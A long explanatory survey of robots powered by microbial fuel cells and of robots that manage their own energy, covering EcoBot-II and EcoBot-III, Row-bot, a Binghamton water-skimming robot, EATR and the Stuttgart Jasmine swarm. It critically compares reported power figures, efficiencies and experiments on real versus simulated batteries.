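To choose a food, the researchers first fed the cells eight refined substances. Chitin, the material of insect shells, gave the most power at 33 microwatts, and starch gave the least at 10. In a second test, a cell with refined chitin produced only 16 microwatts, while one with a whole fly produced 39 and one with a prawn shell 43. The fly needed no grinding, and the bacteria left only the tougher parts of its wings and legs.

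EcoBot-II used the same arrangement of capacitors and thresholds as its predecessor but did more with each burst. Two light sensors, cross-connected to the motors, steered it towards a lamp. It also measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio to a computer. All of this stopped when the capacitors' voltage fell to the lower threshold. The circuit responded to this voltage, but the robot could not sense how much food was left.

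### Fifty centimetres in six hours

Before each trial, the researchers discharged the cells through a resistor for about a day so that the energy for the run would come from the new food. They stopped at a baseline of 35 microamperes rather than zero to avoid killing the bacteria, so some of the current during a run may have come from what was already in the sludge. They then put one fly in each cell and placed the robot 50 centimetres from a pair of halogen lamps, facing at right angles to them.

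Ieropoulos and colleagues report in *Artificial symbiosis* that the robot moved every 14 minutes, for two or three seconds and two or three centimetres at a time, and took about six hours to reach the lamps. It had time for about 25 moves to cover the 50 centimetres, so most moves must have been closer to two centimetres than three. The robot was moving for about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Melhuish and colleagues report the same distance and nearly the same time, but list 42 moves, which would mean the robot moved 1.2 centimetres about every nine minutes. The average speed is 8 centimetres per hour either way, but it is unclear how far the robot went in each burst.

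They also tried other foods and the older cathode:

| Food | Cathode | Time for 50 cm | Energy used | Share of food's energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flies | Ferricyanide | 2.2 hours | 2.55 J | 0.36% |
| Flies | Oxygen | 6.2 hours | 2.67 J | 0.39% |
| Rotten peach | Oxygen | 7.7 hours | 2.43 J | 0.75% |
| Sugar | Oxygen | 15.3 hours | 2.43 J | 0.07% |

The robot was slowest on sugar, although sugar contained by far the most energy. Peach had the best efficiency, partly because a piece of it contained so little energy.

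Over this distance, EcoBot-II was nearly three times slower with oxygen than with ferricyanide. Even with ferricyanide, it was about ten times slower than EcoBot-I. Ieropoulos and colleagues attributed its slowness to its extra tasks, which took some of the energy that EcoBot-I had spent on driving. But the two robots also used different bacteria and food, and no trial separated the effects of these changes.

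### Eleven days on eight flies

For the endurance runs, the researchers put a fly in each cell, placed the lamps 6 metres away and left the robot in an open arena until it stopped completely. It lasted 11 days on average and 12 at most. It travelled about 2 metres on average and 2.15 metres at most, so it never reached the lamps. These figures appear to come from only two runs.

The 2006 paper's results list 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three quarters. Yet the paper concludes that the robot moved about 2 centimetres and sent a temperature reading roughly every 14 minutes for 12 days. This cannot be right, because it would have required more than 1,200 moves. The figure of 14 minutes must come from the short runs, when the food was fresh.

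If each move lasted two or three seconds, as in the short runs, EcoBot-II moved for a total of 5 to 7.5 minutes in 11 days. At its earlier speed, it would have covered the same 2 metres in about a day.

Dwindling food probably slowed the robot, but the cathodes also limited its performance. In another endurance test, the researchers wetted the open cathodes with ferricyanide instead of salt water, once a day for two days. The robot made 296 moves in 45 hours and then stopped. It got 18.5 joules from the same number of flies, almost twice as much as before, in about a sixth of the time.

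Stopping at the lower threshold was harmless, because the bacteria would recharge the capacitors. EcoBot-II reached its lethal limit when the cells could no longer recharge the capacitors to the upper threshold. It could not recover from this by itself, although fresh flies would probably have restarted it. The bench cells had run for 27 days on three feedings.

### How much of a fly became useful energy

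To measure efficiency, Melhuish and colleagues needed to know how much energy a fly contains. They burned half a gram of dried houseflies in a calorimeter, a sealed vessel surrounded by 2 kilograms of water. The water warmed by 1.025 °C. The calorimeter itself absorbed as much heat as another 559 grams of water would have, and it takes 4.186 joules to warm a gram of water by one degree, so the flies released

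1.025 × (2,000 + 559) × 4.186 ≈ 11,000 joules

That is about 22,000 joules per gram. A housefly weighs about 0.02 grams, but only 0.004 grams once dried, so it contains about 88 joules.

The eight flies in an endurance run therefore held 701 joules, of which the robot used 9.5, or 1.35 per cent. That is enough to lift one kilogram about a metre. The short runs were less efficient mainly because they ended when the robot reached the lamps, with most of the food still undigested.

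The same type of cell did better on the bench, where it converted 16 per cent of the flies' energy on average and 22 per cent in the best trial. A bench cell produced about 13 joules per fly, while the robot used 1.2. The bench trials lasted more than twice as long, which explains some of the difference. The robot's wiring may explain more of it, since its cells were connected in series and one weak cell can limit the current through all of them. The robot's figure also appears to include only the energy released in bursts.

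An ordinary battery would have been a much better power source for an 11-day trial. The Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *Energy Autonomy* compares a fuel cell with an AA battery, which weighs a quarter as much, costs a tenth as much and contains about 15,000 joules, enough for almost 1,600 of EcoBot-II's endurance runs. The team says a fuel cell can keep working for as long as its bacteria stay alive, possibly for years, if fresh sewage flows in and waste flows out, but EcoBot-II had no such flow.

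### What people still did

The robot could not catch food or get rid of waste. The researchers loaded the flies by hand and wetted each cathode with 3 millilitres of artificial seawater once a day for at least the first five days. After that, the water formed at the cathode was apparently enough to keep it damp. They also added 10 millilitres of rainwater a week to the bacteria's side of the cells to replace what had seeped through the membrane.

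Melhuish and colleagues wrote that a truly autonomous robot's tasks should require more energy in total than it has at the start of its mission, so that it must find more on the way. EcoBot-II did not meet this standard, since it started with 701 joules of food and stopped after using 9.5. *Artificial symbiosis* credits the robot with only a partial form of energetic autonomy. A 2017 review, *Microbial fuel cells*, likewise concludes that the first two EcoBots did not show that they could sustain themselves, but that EcoBot-III, which could take in food and expel waste, did.

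The team described the robot and its microbes as symbiotic partners, in which the robot houses and feeds the bacteria and they supply it with electricity. In EcoBot-II, however, people fed the bacteria, and driving towards the lamps used energy without bringing the robot closer to food. EcoBot-II could really run out of power whatever route it took, whereas the Lausanne robot's route determined whether its simulated battery ran out.

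### Pulsed behaviour

The team used the term "pulsed behaviour" for acting in short bursts separated by long waits while energy accumulates. The robot had to work this way because, during each burst, it used energy around 200 times faster than the bacteria could provide it. In the short runs, the cells supplied about 0.12 milliwatts, while each burst used some 0.064 joules in two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 milliwatts.

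Melhuish and colleagues argued that a slow energy supply changes how a robot must choose its actions. A robot's program usually picks the most useful action at each moment. With a slow supply, doing nothing is also an option, because each small action uses energy that the robot could have saved for a larger one. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that for such a robot "it's good to be doing nothing".

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot gains 0.4 joules an hour. Sending a temperature reading uses 0.1 joules, and climbing over a kerb to reach a fallen apple takes 1 joule at once. If the robot sends a reading whenever it has enough energy, it will send one every 15 minutes and never reach the apple. To save enough for the climb, it must send nothing for two and a half hours. If it must also use 0.3 joules an hour to keep its bacteria warm, the wait becomes ten hours, and if heating uses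 0.4, it will never save enough.

A robot that chose well would therefore need to measure more than its present charge. In *Imitating Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish (2003) wrote that a low-battery warning would not be enough. The robot would have to track the energy in its capacitors, how fast the cells were supplying more, and the food still undigested inside them. It would also have to monitor the temperature and acidity of the liquid, and stop work if it came across food. This sensing and planning would use energy too.

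The argument is sound, but neither EcoBot tested it. The robots sat idle until the voltage reached a threshold their designers had fixed in advance. They could not wait longer for a bigger burst or skip a radio message to save energy for driving. Ieropoulos and colleagues did not try changing the timing of EcoBot-II's charging cycle, though they thought this might have improved the robot's performance tenfold, because sludge cells build up sulphide while they rest and then deliver a stronger current.

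A robot with a very small solar panel would also have to wait while it saved up energy. But a microbial fuel cell's output also depends on when its bacteria last ate and how long they have rested. *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, by Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues, later presented a simple model of this changing output and used it to power a simulated robot. In related work by Lowe's group, a simulated robot with this kind of simulated energy supply evolved to move its camera in anticipation of what it would need to see, according to the review *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*.

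## EcoBot-III and later robots that feed themselves

EcoBot-II ran on flies that people loaded by hand. The Bristol team wanted the next robot to fetch its own food and water and get rid of its own waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that the new robot ran for seven days on sewage sludge before a mechanical failure that people had to repair.

EcoBot-III had 48 fuel cells, compared with eight in EcoBot-II. According to RobAid's *EcoBot-III robot can be powered by sewage waste*, it weighed 6 kilograms, nearly eight times as much as EcoBot-II, and looked like a three-tiered wedding cake. The digestive system was at the top, with two rings of 24 cells below it.

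### One feeding cycle

The team tested the robot in EcoWorld, an enclosed, temperature-controlled arena. According to The Engineer, the robot moved along a stainless steel track inside the arena between a supply of liquid food and a supply of tap water.

At the feeder, the robot drew the liquid into an artificial stomach and stirred it with enzymes that break food down into substances the bacteria can use more easily. A pump then sent the digested liquid to the upper ring of cells, and the overflow dropped into the lower ring. Overflow from the lower ring ran into a trough, and the robot pumped it back up for another pass. Boing Boing (2010), citing a New Scientist article, reported that Ieropoulos considered this recycling the key to making the gut work.

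Solid material settled in the stomach. Once a day a peristaltic pump, which squeezes a tube in waves as the gut does, pushed it out into a litter tray. The cathodes needed water, so the robot also took in more to replace what had evaporated.

Even with the recycling, the robot used only about 1 per cent of the energy in its food, according to *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut* (2010).

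### Foraging or docking

Ieropoulos told Scientific American that EcoBot-III "collects its own food and water from the environment". The robot had to move to reach its food, so moving helped it replace the energy it used, whereas EcoBot-II had spent its energy driving towards lamps. EcoBot-III also digested the food and expelled the waste itself.

However, EcoBot-III's way of getting food was closer to docking than to foraging. People had built the feeder, filled it with a prepared liquid and laid a track to it, so the robot did not have to search for, recognise or catch its food. Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) later wrote in *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* that such robots could work only in a controlled environment, where they fed from specially designed dispensers. The arena's thermostat also kept EcoBot-III's bacteria warm, so the robot did not have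 to use its own energy to heat them.

The designers had also intended the robot to feed on flies, which it would attract with scent and ultraviolet light. But the seven-day run used only sludge, and the team left fly-catching to a planned EcoBot-IV. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that they would test it by working out how long the robot could run on its starting energy, then putting it in a closed arena with maggots. If it ran for longer, the extra energy must have come from flies that had hatched and that the robot had caught.

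EcoBot-III needs a similar test. EcoBot-II lasted 11 days on average without taking in food after the start, so a seven-day run does not by itself prove that a robot lived on what it collected. EcoBot-III had pumps to power and probably used its energy faster, but only a run with an empty feeder would show how much faster. The 2025 review *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells* still lists only three EcoBots, which suggests that the team never reported a working EcoBot-IV.

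### How little power the cells supplied

The Engineer reports that each of EcoBot-III's cells could sustain an output of at most "50W", which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts. All 48 cells could then supply at most 2.4 milliwatts, or about 1,450 joules over seven days, a tenth of the energy in an AA battery.

A small wheeled robot that draws 1 watt while driving and running its program would need about 417 times EcoBot-III's 2.4 milliwatts. The 1-watt figure is an assumption, but a modest one, since New Atlas gives a rating of 0.75 watts for the single paddle motor of Row-bot, a later robot from Bristol. On EcoBot-III's supply, the wheeled robot could drive for one second in every seven minutes, or three and a half minutes a day, and only if it had no pumps to run and lost no energy in storage.

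To drive continuously, it would need 20,000 cells. If each weighed 80 grams, like EcoBot-II's, the cells would weigh 1.6 tonnes in total, and a robot carrying that load would need far more than 1 watt. Capacitors would not help, because they only store energy.

The low power supply also limits computing. If a camera and a processor capable of recognising a fly drew half a watt between them, 2.4 milliwatts could run them for about seven minutes a day, and the robot would miss any fly that landed at another time. It could keep a simple light sensor on permanently, but not a program that monitors its surroundings and plans a route. *Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics*, a 2021 review, also links the low power of these cells to limits on computation and movement.

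Flies would not have given EcoBot-III much energy either. At full output, its cells would deliver 207 joules a day. The Bristol team's bench cells got about 13 joules from a fly, and EcoBot-II got 1.2. EcoBot-III would have had to catch 16 flies a day at the bench cells' rate, or about 170 at EcoBot-II's.

The underlying problem is that bacteria release electrons slowly, so a cell needs a large electrode to produce much power. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* compares three kinds of fuel cell:

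| Type of fuel cell | Power per square centimetre | Area needed for 1 watt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biological | about 1 mW | 1,000 cm² |
| Methanol | about 60 mW | 17 cm² |
| Polymer electrolyte membrane | 300–400 mW | about 3 cm² |

The last type usually runs on hydrogen, which a robot is unlikely to find lying in a field.

### A robot that would burn its food

Burning food releases its energy much faster than digesting it. The Energetically Autonomous Tactile Robot, or EATR, was a project backed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a robot that would gather plant matter and burn it to run an engine. In July 2009, news reports claimed that it might feed on corpses on the battlefield. The companies developing it, Robotic Technology Inc. and Cyclone Power Technologies, replied publicly that it would run on fuels such as twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and that desecrating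 the dead is a war crime. A year later, Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) still described in the future tense how EATR would get its energy. Cyclone worked on the engine, but it seems that nobody built a complete robot that found and burned its own fuel. Wet food also burns poorly, and the Bristol team argued that their cells could use a wider range of fuels, including waste water.

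### Row-bot

Another way to deal with the shortage of power is to reduce the energy a robot spends on feeding. *Low Power Microrobotics Utilizing Biologically Inspired Energy Generation*, by Scott, Tender and Arnold, describes a project, funded by NASA in 2011 and 2012, to combine microbial fuel cells with electronics and ways of moving that need little energy. In Bristol, Hemma Philamore designed a robot that would float in its food.

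Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues (2015) based the robot in *Row-bot* on the water boatman, an insect that rows through ponds. Its stomach was a single fuel cell with a flexible opening at each end. University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* explains the intended cycle. The robot opens its mouth and rows forward so dirty water flows into the cell. It then closes its mouth and waits while bacteria digest what is in the water. Once it has stored enough energy, it rows to a new place and repeats the cycle. In a polluted pond, it would only need to move away from water it had already used, rather than look for a feeder.

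For this to work, each meal has to provide enough energy to get the next one. In their 2016 paper on a closely related robot, Philamore and colleagues write the condition as

E_harvested > E_body

where E_harvested is the electrical energy the robot collects from its fuel cell and E_body is the electrical energy it uses, including what it spends on feeding. Their measurements show how difficult this is:

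| Quantity | Energy |
|---|---:|
| Mechanical work to open and close the mouth | 0.20 J |
| Electricity a small test motor used to do that work | 5.59 J |
| Electricity the first full set-up used to work the mouth and move the robot | 345 J |
| Average energy harvested from the stomach | 2.64 J |

The mouth was a thin sheet of plastic that cost less than 50 pence, and folding and unfolding it took very little work. But the test motor turned less than 4 per cent of its electricity into movement, so it used twice as much energy as the stomach supplied. The first full set-up, with a hobby servo motor and an Arduino control board, used about 130 times as much. The researchers then chose more efficient motors and fitted them to a copy of the robot that contained no bacteria. They powered this copy from capacitors charged with 2.64 joules, and a person worked the switches.

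The version with bacteria took 25 meals between day 45 and day 401 of the experiment, about one every two weeks. It floated in a 10-litre container of acetate, yeast extract and other nutrients, which the researchers renewed before each meal. A meal was due whenever the cell's output fell below 1 microwatt.

The 2015 Row-bot experiment also used two separate systems. One produced electricity from bacteria, and a duplicate rowed and opened the mouth. The first produced more energy than the second used, and Philamore and colleagues call this the first demonstration of energetic autonomy in a swimming robot powered by a microbial fuel cell. The result is good evidence that such a robot can produce as much energy as it uses. But a robot that feeds itself must also store the energy, switch its own motors and repeat the process after the next meal, and no single machine in the experiment did all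 of this. New Atlas reported that the team planned to add monitoring, control and switching circuits next, which would all draw on the same small energy supply.

### Muscles and starvation

The Bristol group also tried replacing motors with artificial muscles, strips of plastic and metal that bend when a voltage moves charged particles inside them. These muscles work at 1 to 3 volts, which is closer to what a fuel cell can provide. In *Sub-millilitre Microbial Fuel Cell Power for Soft Robots*, a fuel cell smaller than a millilitre charged two capacitors, which then drove one of these muscles through several cycles.

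In *An Energy-Autonomous Robotic Tadpole with Single Membrane Stomach and Tail*, Philamore, Rossiter and Ieropoulos (2015) used one strip as both the tail of a small swimming robot and the membrane in its fuel cell. Laboratory equipment powered the tail, and the robot did not swim by itself. At 1 volt, the tip of the tail moved less than a tenth of a millimetre. The cells that used the strip as a membrane produced less than 0.1 volts.

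More encouragingly, the tadpole experiment showed that some cells could recover from a long period without food. The researchers left the cells unfed for 168 days, during which their voltage was negligible. A person then gave them their first meal with a syringe, and by the third meal the cells with ordinary membranes had recovered roughly their earlier voltage. Bacteria can thus survive for months without food, but a robot that depends on them would reach its lethal limit much sooner, because with almost no voltage from its cells it could not open its mouth to eat.

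### A water-skimming robot from Binghamton

The best recent candidate for a robot that moves on power from its own bacteria is a small machine that skims across water. Seokheun Choi, Anwar Elhadad and Yang Gao presented it at Binghamton University in New York State in 2024. According to the university's *Self-powered mechanical ‘bugs’ could run on ocean bacteria to detect environmental data*, it produced close to 1 milliwatt, enough to move and to run simple sensors. That is about 40 per cent of EcoBot-III's maximum output from 48 cells. *Bioinspired underwater soft robots* (2025) gives the machine's output as 135 microwatts per square centimetre, so 1 milliwatt would require a little over 7 square centimetres.

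Nutrients enter through a surface that attracts water on one side and repels it on the other. When it is too cold or there is nothing to eat, the bacteria turn into spores, a dormant form that can survive for a long time, and become active again when conditions improve. This could help with starvation, at least if nutrients can reach the bacteria without the robot doing anything.

The robot takes in whatever is dissolved in the water around it, so it depends on its surroundings for energy but does not forage as SlugBot was meant to. The team has also not yet shown that it works at sea. They used common bacteria, and Choi said they still had to study which species live in the parts of the ocean where the robots might work.

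### From robots to urinals

Much of the Bristol group's later work was on fuel cells that stay in one place. The researchers turned to urine as a fuel. *Waste powers autonomous robots*, an article from the EU research service CORDIS, describes it as very effective in early tests. They planned a portable urinal for music festivals, with a stack of cells to generate electricity. By 2020, Ieropoulos had funding from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation for PEE POWER, a project to improve sanitation in poorer countries, according to the review *Urine in Bioelectrochemical Systems*. Wessex Water, a utility that had worked with the team on EcoBot-III, was installing a trial stack at its treatment works when The Engineer visited the laboratory.

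A stationary fuel cell avoids most of the difficulties the robots faced because its fuel arrives through a pipe, already liquid, and it does not have to move its own weight. In 2019, You and colleagues turned house bricks into fuel cells and fed them urine or waste water. *A Review of Potential Electrochemical Applications in Buildings for Energy Capture* reports that each brick produced at most 1.2 milliwatts. Powering the 1-watt wheeled robot would take about 830 bricks, which is more than it could carry but an ordinary number for a wall.

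The EcoBot team knew that many people thought microbial fuel cells belonged in wastewater treatment plants. In *Microbial fuel cells for robotics*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2012) argued that no other alternative technology turns organic waste directly into electricity, and that robots would therefore need the cells to operate by themselves in many environments. The first claim depends on the word "directly", since EATR was meant to produce electricity or motion by burning organic matter. The conclusion also assumes that a robot has to get its energy from waste, but a solar panel would be enough where there is sufficient light.

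Some researchers still hope to build such robots. *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications* (2021) describes a temperature sensor made from fuel cells as an early step towards a "living" robot between a mouse and a rat in size. But batteries remain the main source of power for soft underwater robots, according to the 2025 review that covers the Binghamton machine. *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism*, a review from January 2026, still lists the lack of a suitable, long-lasting and renewable power source as a central obstacle for very small robots. As of 2026, no robot appears to have found, caught and digested food that nobody had prepared for it, then used the energy to catch more.

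In Robohub's *robot stomachs powering machines with garbage and pee*, Ieropoulos says that a robot vacuum cleaner might one day pick up food scraps in the kitchen as fuel, but that it would be simpler to connect its fixed charging station to the toilet or the kitchen sink. The bacteria would then power the station, and the robot would only have to find its way back there, as Grey Walter's tortoises were meant to do.

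## What the need for energy added to behaviour

Bristol's Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab predicted "a paradigm shift" in how designers make robots choose their actions, once robots had to search for food and wait whenever they were short of energy. More recently, *AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) argues that thinking in living things is inseparable from managing energy, and that artificial general intelligence will need a similar internal pressure.

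One way to test such claims is to compare a robot that has a real battery with one that has a simulated battery, which still needs to recharge but does not depend on real energy. If the two behave the same way, the behaviour came from the need and the rules of the experiment, and real energy added nothing.

Few robots have had both a real battery and real choices about when to recharge it. Kernbach (2011), in *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms*, describes one group that did, a swarm of up to 50 very small robots called Jasmine at the University of Stuttgart. They compare with the earlier robots and simulations as follows:

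| Case | Kind of energy | What happened at zero | Could the controller sense the charge? | What changed with the charge | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Walter's tortoises | Real battery, no gauge | The tortoise stopped | No, but its amplifiers weakened | By design, whether a bright lamp repelled it | Hutch, lamp and charger |
| Lausanne robot | Simulated battery | The trial ended | Yes | Whether it roamed or went to the light | Power through a cable, instant recharging |
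| Physical Cyber Rodents | Real battery | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing clearly shown | Battery packs, main rewards |
| Simulated Cyber Rodents | Simulated battery | The individual died | Yes | Whether it foraged or waited for a partner | Packs that reappeared, main rewards |
| Kanagawa and Doya's agents | Simulated battery | Death became more likely | Yes | Chances of birth and death; effect on movement unclear | Food, a body for each newborn |
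| EcoBot-II | Power from bacteria | The robot physically stopped | Only the voltage of its capacitors | Whether it moved or waited | Flies, seawater, rainwater |
| Stuttgart swarm | Measured real battery | The robot stopped until a person helped | Yes | How urgently it looked for a dock | Powered docks, rescue |

### Why simulated energy produced more varied behaviour

The Lausanne robot and the simulated Cyber Rodents showed the most varied responses to a falling charge, but their batteries were simulated. EcoBot-II and EcoBot-III, which ran on their food, had almost no choices to make. The Stuttgart swarm is a partial exception. Its robots had real batteries and could put off recharging to finish a task, but their designers set the voltages at which they did so.

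Real energy may not be the reason for the simpler behaviour, because the robots also differed in many other ways. The Lausanne robot had a cable that could power a neural network continuously, while EcoBot-II had about 0.12 milliwatts for everything it did. Simulated batteries also allowed the thousands of short trials that evolution needs to produce anything complicated.

Running out of real energy is also harder for a robot to learn from, because some part of it must still work afterwards to record the failure. Tucker (2014), in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism*, proposes a circuit that would shut a robot down if it failed to recharge and could also erase its memory. This would make running out more serious, but a robot with an erased memory could not learn to avoid it. As an alternative, Tucker proposes storing the experience in memory that survives without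 power, so that the robot can use it when it restarts. The paper describes no test of either version.

Evolution can make use of deaths because other individuals survive. In these experiments, though, death usually meant replacing a program. In the general scheme for embodied evolution that Bredeche and colleagues describe, a robot whose "virtual energy" runs out may replace its controller with a new one built from stored genotypes, and its body carries on.

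### When to go back

The Lausanne robot's return to the charger depended on its battery reading, which was only a count of control steps. A real battery gauge with the same readings would have given the network the same input, so the robot did not need real energy to time its return.

Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Two-Level Reinforcement Learning Framework for Self-Sustained Personal Robots*, used a simulated battery to teach the companion robot Miro-E when to stop playing and recharge. The program divided the charge into seven levels, from 6 (full) to 0. The simulated robot earned 100 points each time it chose to play and lost 100 each time it chose to go to the dock. If its battery ran out, it lost 100 points for every step it had taken since its last charge. By the end of 200 episodes, it valued playing more than going to the dock until the charge fell to between levels 2 and 1,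 when the preference reversed. Fujii and colleagues matched this point to about 4.4 volts on the robot's battery.

The rules of the simulation largely explain the result. An episode ended at level 0 only if the robot was playing, so the robot could not fail on its way to the dock and had no reason to leave before the last level. The charge a real Miro-E uses to reach the dock depends on the distance, which the learning program did not take into account. Fujii and colleagues report no trial of the 4.4-volt threshold on a real robot, though they say an earlier study had demonstrated an Aibo robot dog that could operate for long periods without running out of charge.

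Real batteries are also more complicated than a steadily falling number. Their voltage dips when the motors draw a heavy current and recovers when the motors stop, and an old battery holds less charge than a new one. In a Jasmine robot, a voltage below 3 volts could make the microcontroller restart, so a shortage of energy could disrupt the program meant to deal with it. By contrast, the Lausanne robot's network worked as well with one step of charge left as with 50.

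In Grey Walter's tortoises, a weak battery was supposed to change the behaviour directly, without a gauge or a rule about low charge. But a timer that slowly turned down the amplifiers should have had the same effect on a tortoise powered from the mains.

An experiment could test whether running on real energy improves a robot's timing in returning to the charger. Two groups of identical robots would learn or evolve under the same rules, one on real batteries and the other on cable power with simulated batteries that copied the discharge of new real ones. The experimenters would then put the controllers from both groups into robots with real batteries, some new and some worn, and count how often the robots with each group's controllers ran out of energy before reaching the charger.

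If the controllers from the cable group did as well as the others, real energy would have added nothing. If they failed only on worn batteries, the experimenters could add worn batteries to the simulation and try again. If the controllers then succeeded, it would mean that the robots had needed better information about batteries and that the risk of actually stopping had made no difference.

### Feeding or doing something else

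Simulated Cyber Rodents that waited for a partner had less time to capture battery packs. This trade-off depended on a quantity that ran down, but the quantity did not have to be energy. The program could have subtracted one "point" at every step, added 100 for each pack and used the total to set the chance of having offspring. The arithmetic would have been the same, so the same strategies would have evolved.

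The need for energy did affect behaviour. If packs had no effect on survival or the chance of having offspring, evolution would presumably favour robots that spent nearly all their time trying to mate. A robot would then gain little from capturing a pack, except being able to mate again sooner.

The way energy was simulated could also have distorted the trade-off. Elfwing and Doya took one unit of energy from an individual at every step, whatever it was doing, but a real robot uses less power when it waits than when it drives at full speed. The trackers in the clearest mixed population waited for 21.5 per cent of their lives, or 258 of 1,200 steps. If waiting had used half a unit per step, a tracker that lived all 1,200 steps would have saved 129 units, more than it gained from a battery pack. A forager, which hardly ever waited, would have saved about 4. Lower energy use while waiting might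 therefore have reduced the share of foragers in the population. The actual saving would depend on how much the trackers moved while waiting, since they kept adjusting their positions.

Three versions of the mating experiment would separate these effects. In the first, an individual with no energy would survive but could not have offspring until it captured a pack. If the same strategies evolved, the threat of death had contributed little. In the second, each simulated movement would use energy according to the current measured in a real Cyber Rodent. The third would use physical robots that had to run on the packs they captured. It would be very slow, but comparing it with the second would show what the simulation still left out.

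*Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2025) comes close to such a control experiment. Its artificial agent, modelled on desert lizards, moved between places to keep its internal temperature within limits, and also had to manage energy, water, security and mating. The agent could sense these needs. It was more efficient and stable than a control agent that could not, and it served the different needs more fairly. This is evidence that sensing a shortage helps an agent divide its time. However, both agents had the needs, so the comparison does not show what the needs themselves added to behaviour.

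Measuring the energy each action uses is another way to make the trade-off more realistic. A project at the University of Tsukuba, done partly at Waseda University, developed outdoor robots that used their energy balance as a score. The robots measured the current flowing into and out of their batteries to calculate how much energy they gained and used during each action. They then learned which actions kept them supplied with energy. For a hypothetical robot with a solar panel, using 40 joules to drive out of the shade and gaining 100 in the sun would score 60. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, the experimenters set how much energy each movement used.

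The university's description gives no results. It suggests that energy balance could be a universal score for robots, but a robot scored only on energy could do best by parking in the sun with its motors off. It would survive, as a Lausanne robot would have by sitting on the charging patch, but nothing would make it do other work. To test whether measuring the current helped, the experimenters could give a second robot a fixed table of estimated energy use, then put both on rough ground or in poor light, where the estimates would be wrong.

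### Queues and dead robots at real docks

The Jasmine robots had to share their chargers. A dock was a wall with two copper strips, and a robot charged by pressing two wires on its front against them. Each slot sent out a signal that a robot could detect from 10 to 15 centimetres away. A charging robot blocked the signal with its body, so other robots did not head for its slot.

A full battery lasted about an hour and a quarter. The robot monitored its voltage and behaved accordingly:

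| Battery voltage | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 3.05 V | Stop and wait for a person |
| 3.05 to 3.2 V | Look for a dock, whatever the current task |
| 3.2 to 3.7 V | Look for a dock if the shortage outweighs the task |
| 4.0 V, while charging | Charged enough to leave and free the slot |
| 4.2 V, while charging | Fully charged |

In the middle range, the robot went to look for a dock if its level of discharge was higher than the priority of its task, for example 0.7 against 0.6. Unlike McFarland and Spier's rule, this one did not use the cue, so it still worked when no charger was in view. Once the voltage fell below 3.2 volts, the robot had three to five minutes to find a dock before it crossed its lethal limit.

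Kernbach measured the swarm's efficiency as the share of time spent on useful work:

Φ = t_task / (t_task + t_recharging)

Each minute of work required about a minute of charging, so robots could spend at most half their time working, an efficiency of 0.5. A robot working alone reached 0.45 to 0.48. Swarms reached only 0.18 with strategies that were mostly hand-written, and up to 0.33 with strategies modelled on animals. At 0.33, robots spent about two minutes not working for every minute of work, although charging required only one. At 0.18, they spent more than four and a half. Robots lost time crowding round the docks, and some with plenty of charge occupied slots that others needed urgently.

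In one experiment, a few robots ran out of energy near the docks, and their bodies formed a barrier across the arena. The robots on the far side could no longer reach a charger, so they were going to run out too. Elfwing and Doya's simulations removed any individual that ran out of energy, so it could not block the others.

The way dead robots block the paths of others is probably the best argument for using real energy, since an experimenter who had not seen it might not have thought to simulate it. Once known, though, the effect is easy to simulate by leaving dead robots where they stop. Repeating the Stuttgart experiment with a person removing each robot as soon as it stopped would show how many of the later failures came from blocked paths and how many from a shortage of docks.

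Kernbach proposed a much more ambitious solution, in which the robots would join into a larger "organism" that could climb over the barrier and reach the docks. The group tested the connecting mechanism on 13 prototypes but had only planned the strategies for finding energy as an organism. One difficulty was that an organism might try many things before any succeeded, and some attempts could destroy it, whereas a single robot got feedback on its search for energy within a few minutes. Starting to look for a dock earlier would be a simpler way to avoid the barrier, but it would leave the robots less time to work.

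### Waiting for energy to build up

EcoBot-II's pulsed behaviour required no decision by the robot, and any equally weak power source should produce the same rhythm. A laboratory power supply delivering a steady 0.12 milliwatts would take about nine minutes to provide the 0.064 joules needed for one burst, which is close to the interval implied by the 42 moves that Melhuish and colleagues list.

If the robot could choose how long to wait, the bacteria could affect its behaviour. Sludge cells may give a stronger current after a rest, so the robot might learn to take longer breaks than one with a steady supply.

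Two simulations from 2010 let a robot's behaviour adapt to such a supply. One was Lowe and colleagues' simulation of a robot with a movable camera. In the other, by Montebelli and colleagues, the robot had to keep both the food energy available to the bacteria and the water at the cathode within workable limits. A genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution, adapted the robot to its surroundings. In the robots that kept themselves supplied, both quantities influenced their behaviour. Such a robot could in principle respond differently to a shortage of food and a shortage of water, while the physical EcoBot-II could only stop and recharge its capacitors.

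The researchers also compared continuous activity with pulsed behaviour as ways for the simulated robot to stay supplied with energy, and both worked. The physical EcoBot-II could not have driven continuously, so the simulated robot probably had an easier energy budget.

A slow internal change may be useful even without a detailed model of bacteria. In *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke gave a simple simulated robot an internal bodily quantity that changed much more slowly than its sensor readings. A robot that only reacts to its sensors normally does the same thing whenever it gets the same readings. If a slowly changing quantity also affects the reaction, the robot can approach a light at one time and ignore it at another. Its body then acts as a kind of memory, because the quantity depends on the past minutes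 or hours. The quantity could be a battery level, but it could also be a temperature or a number in a program.

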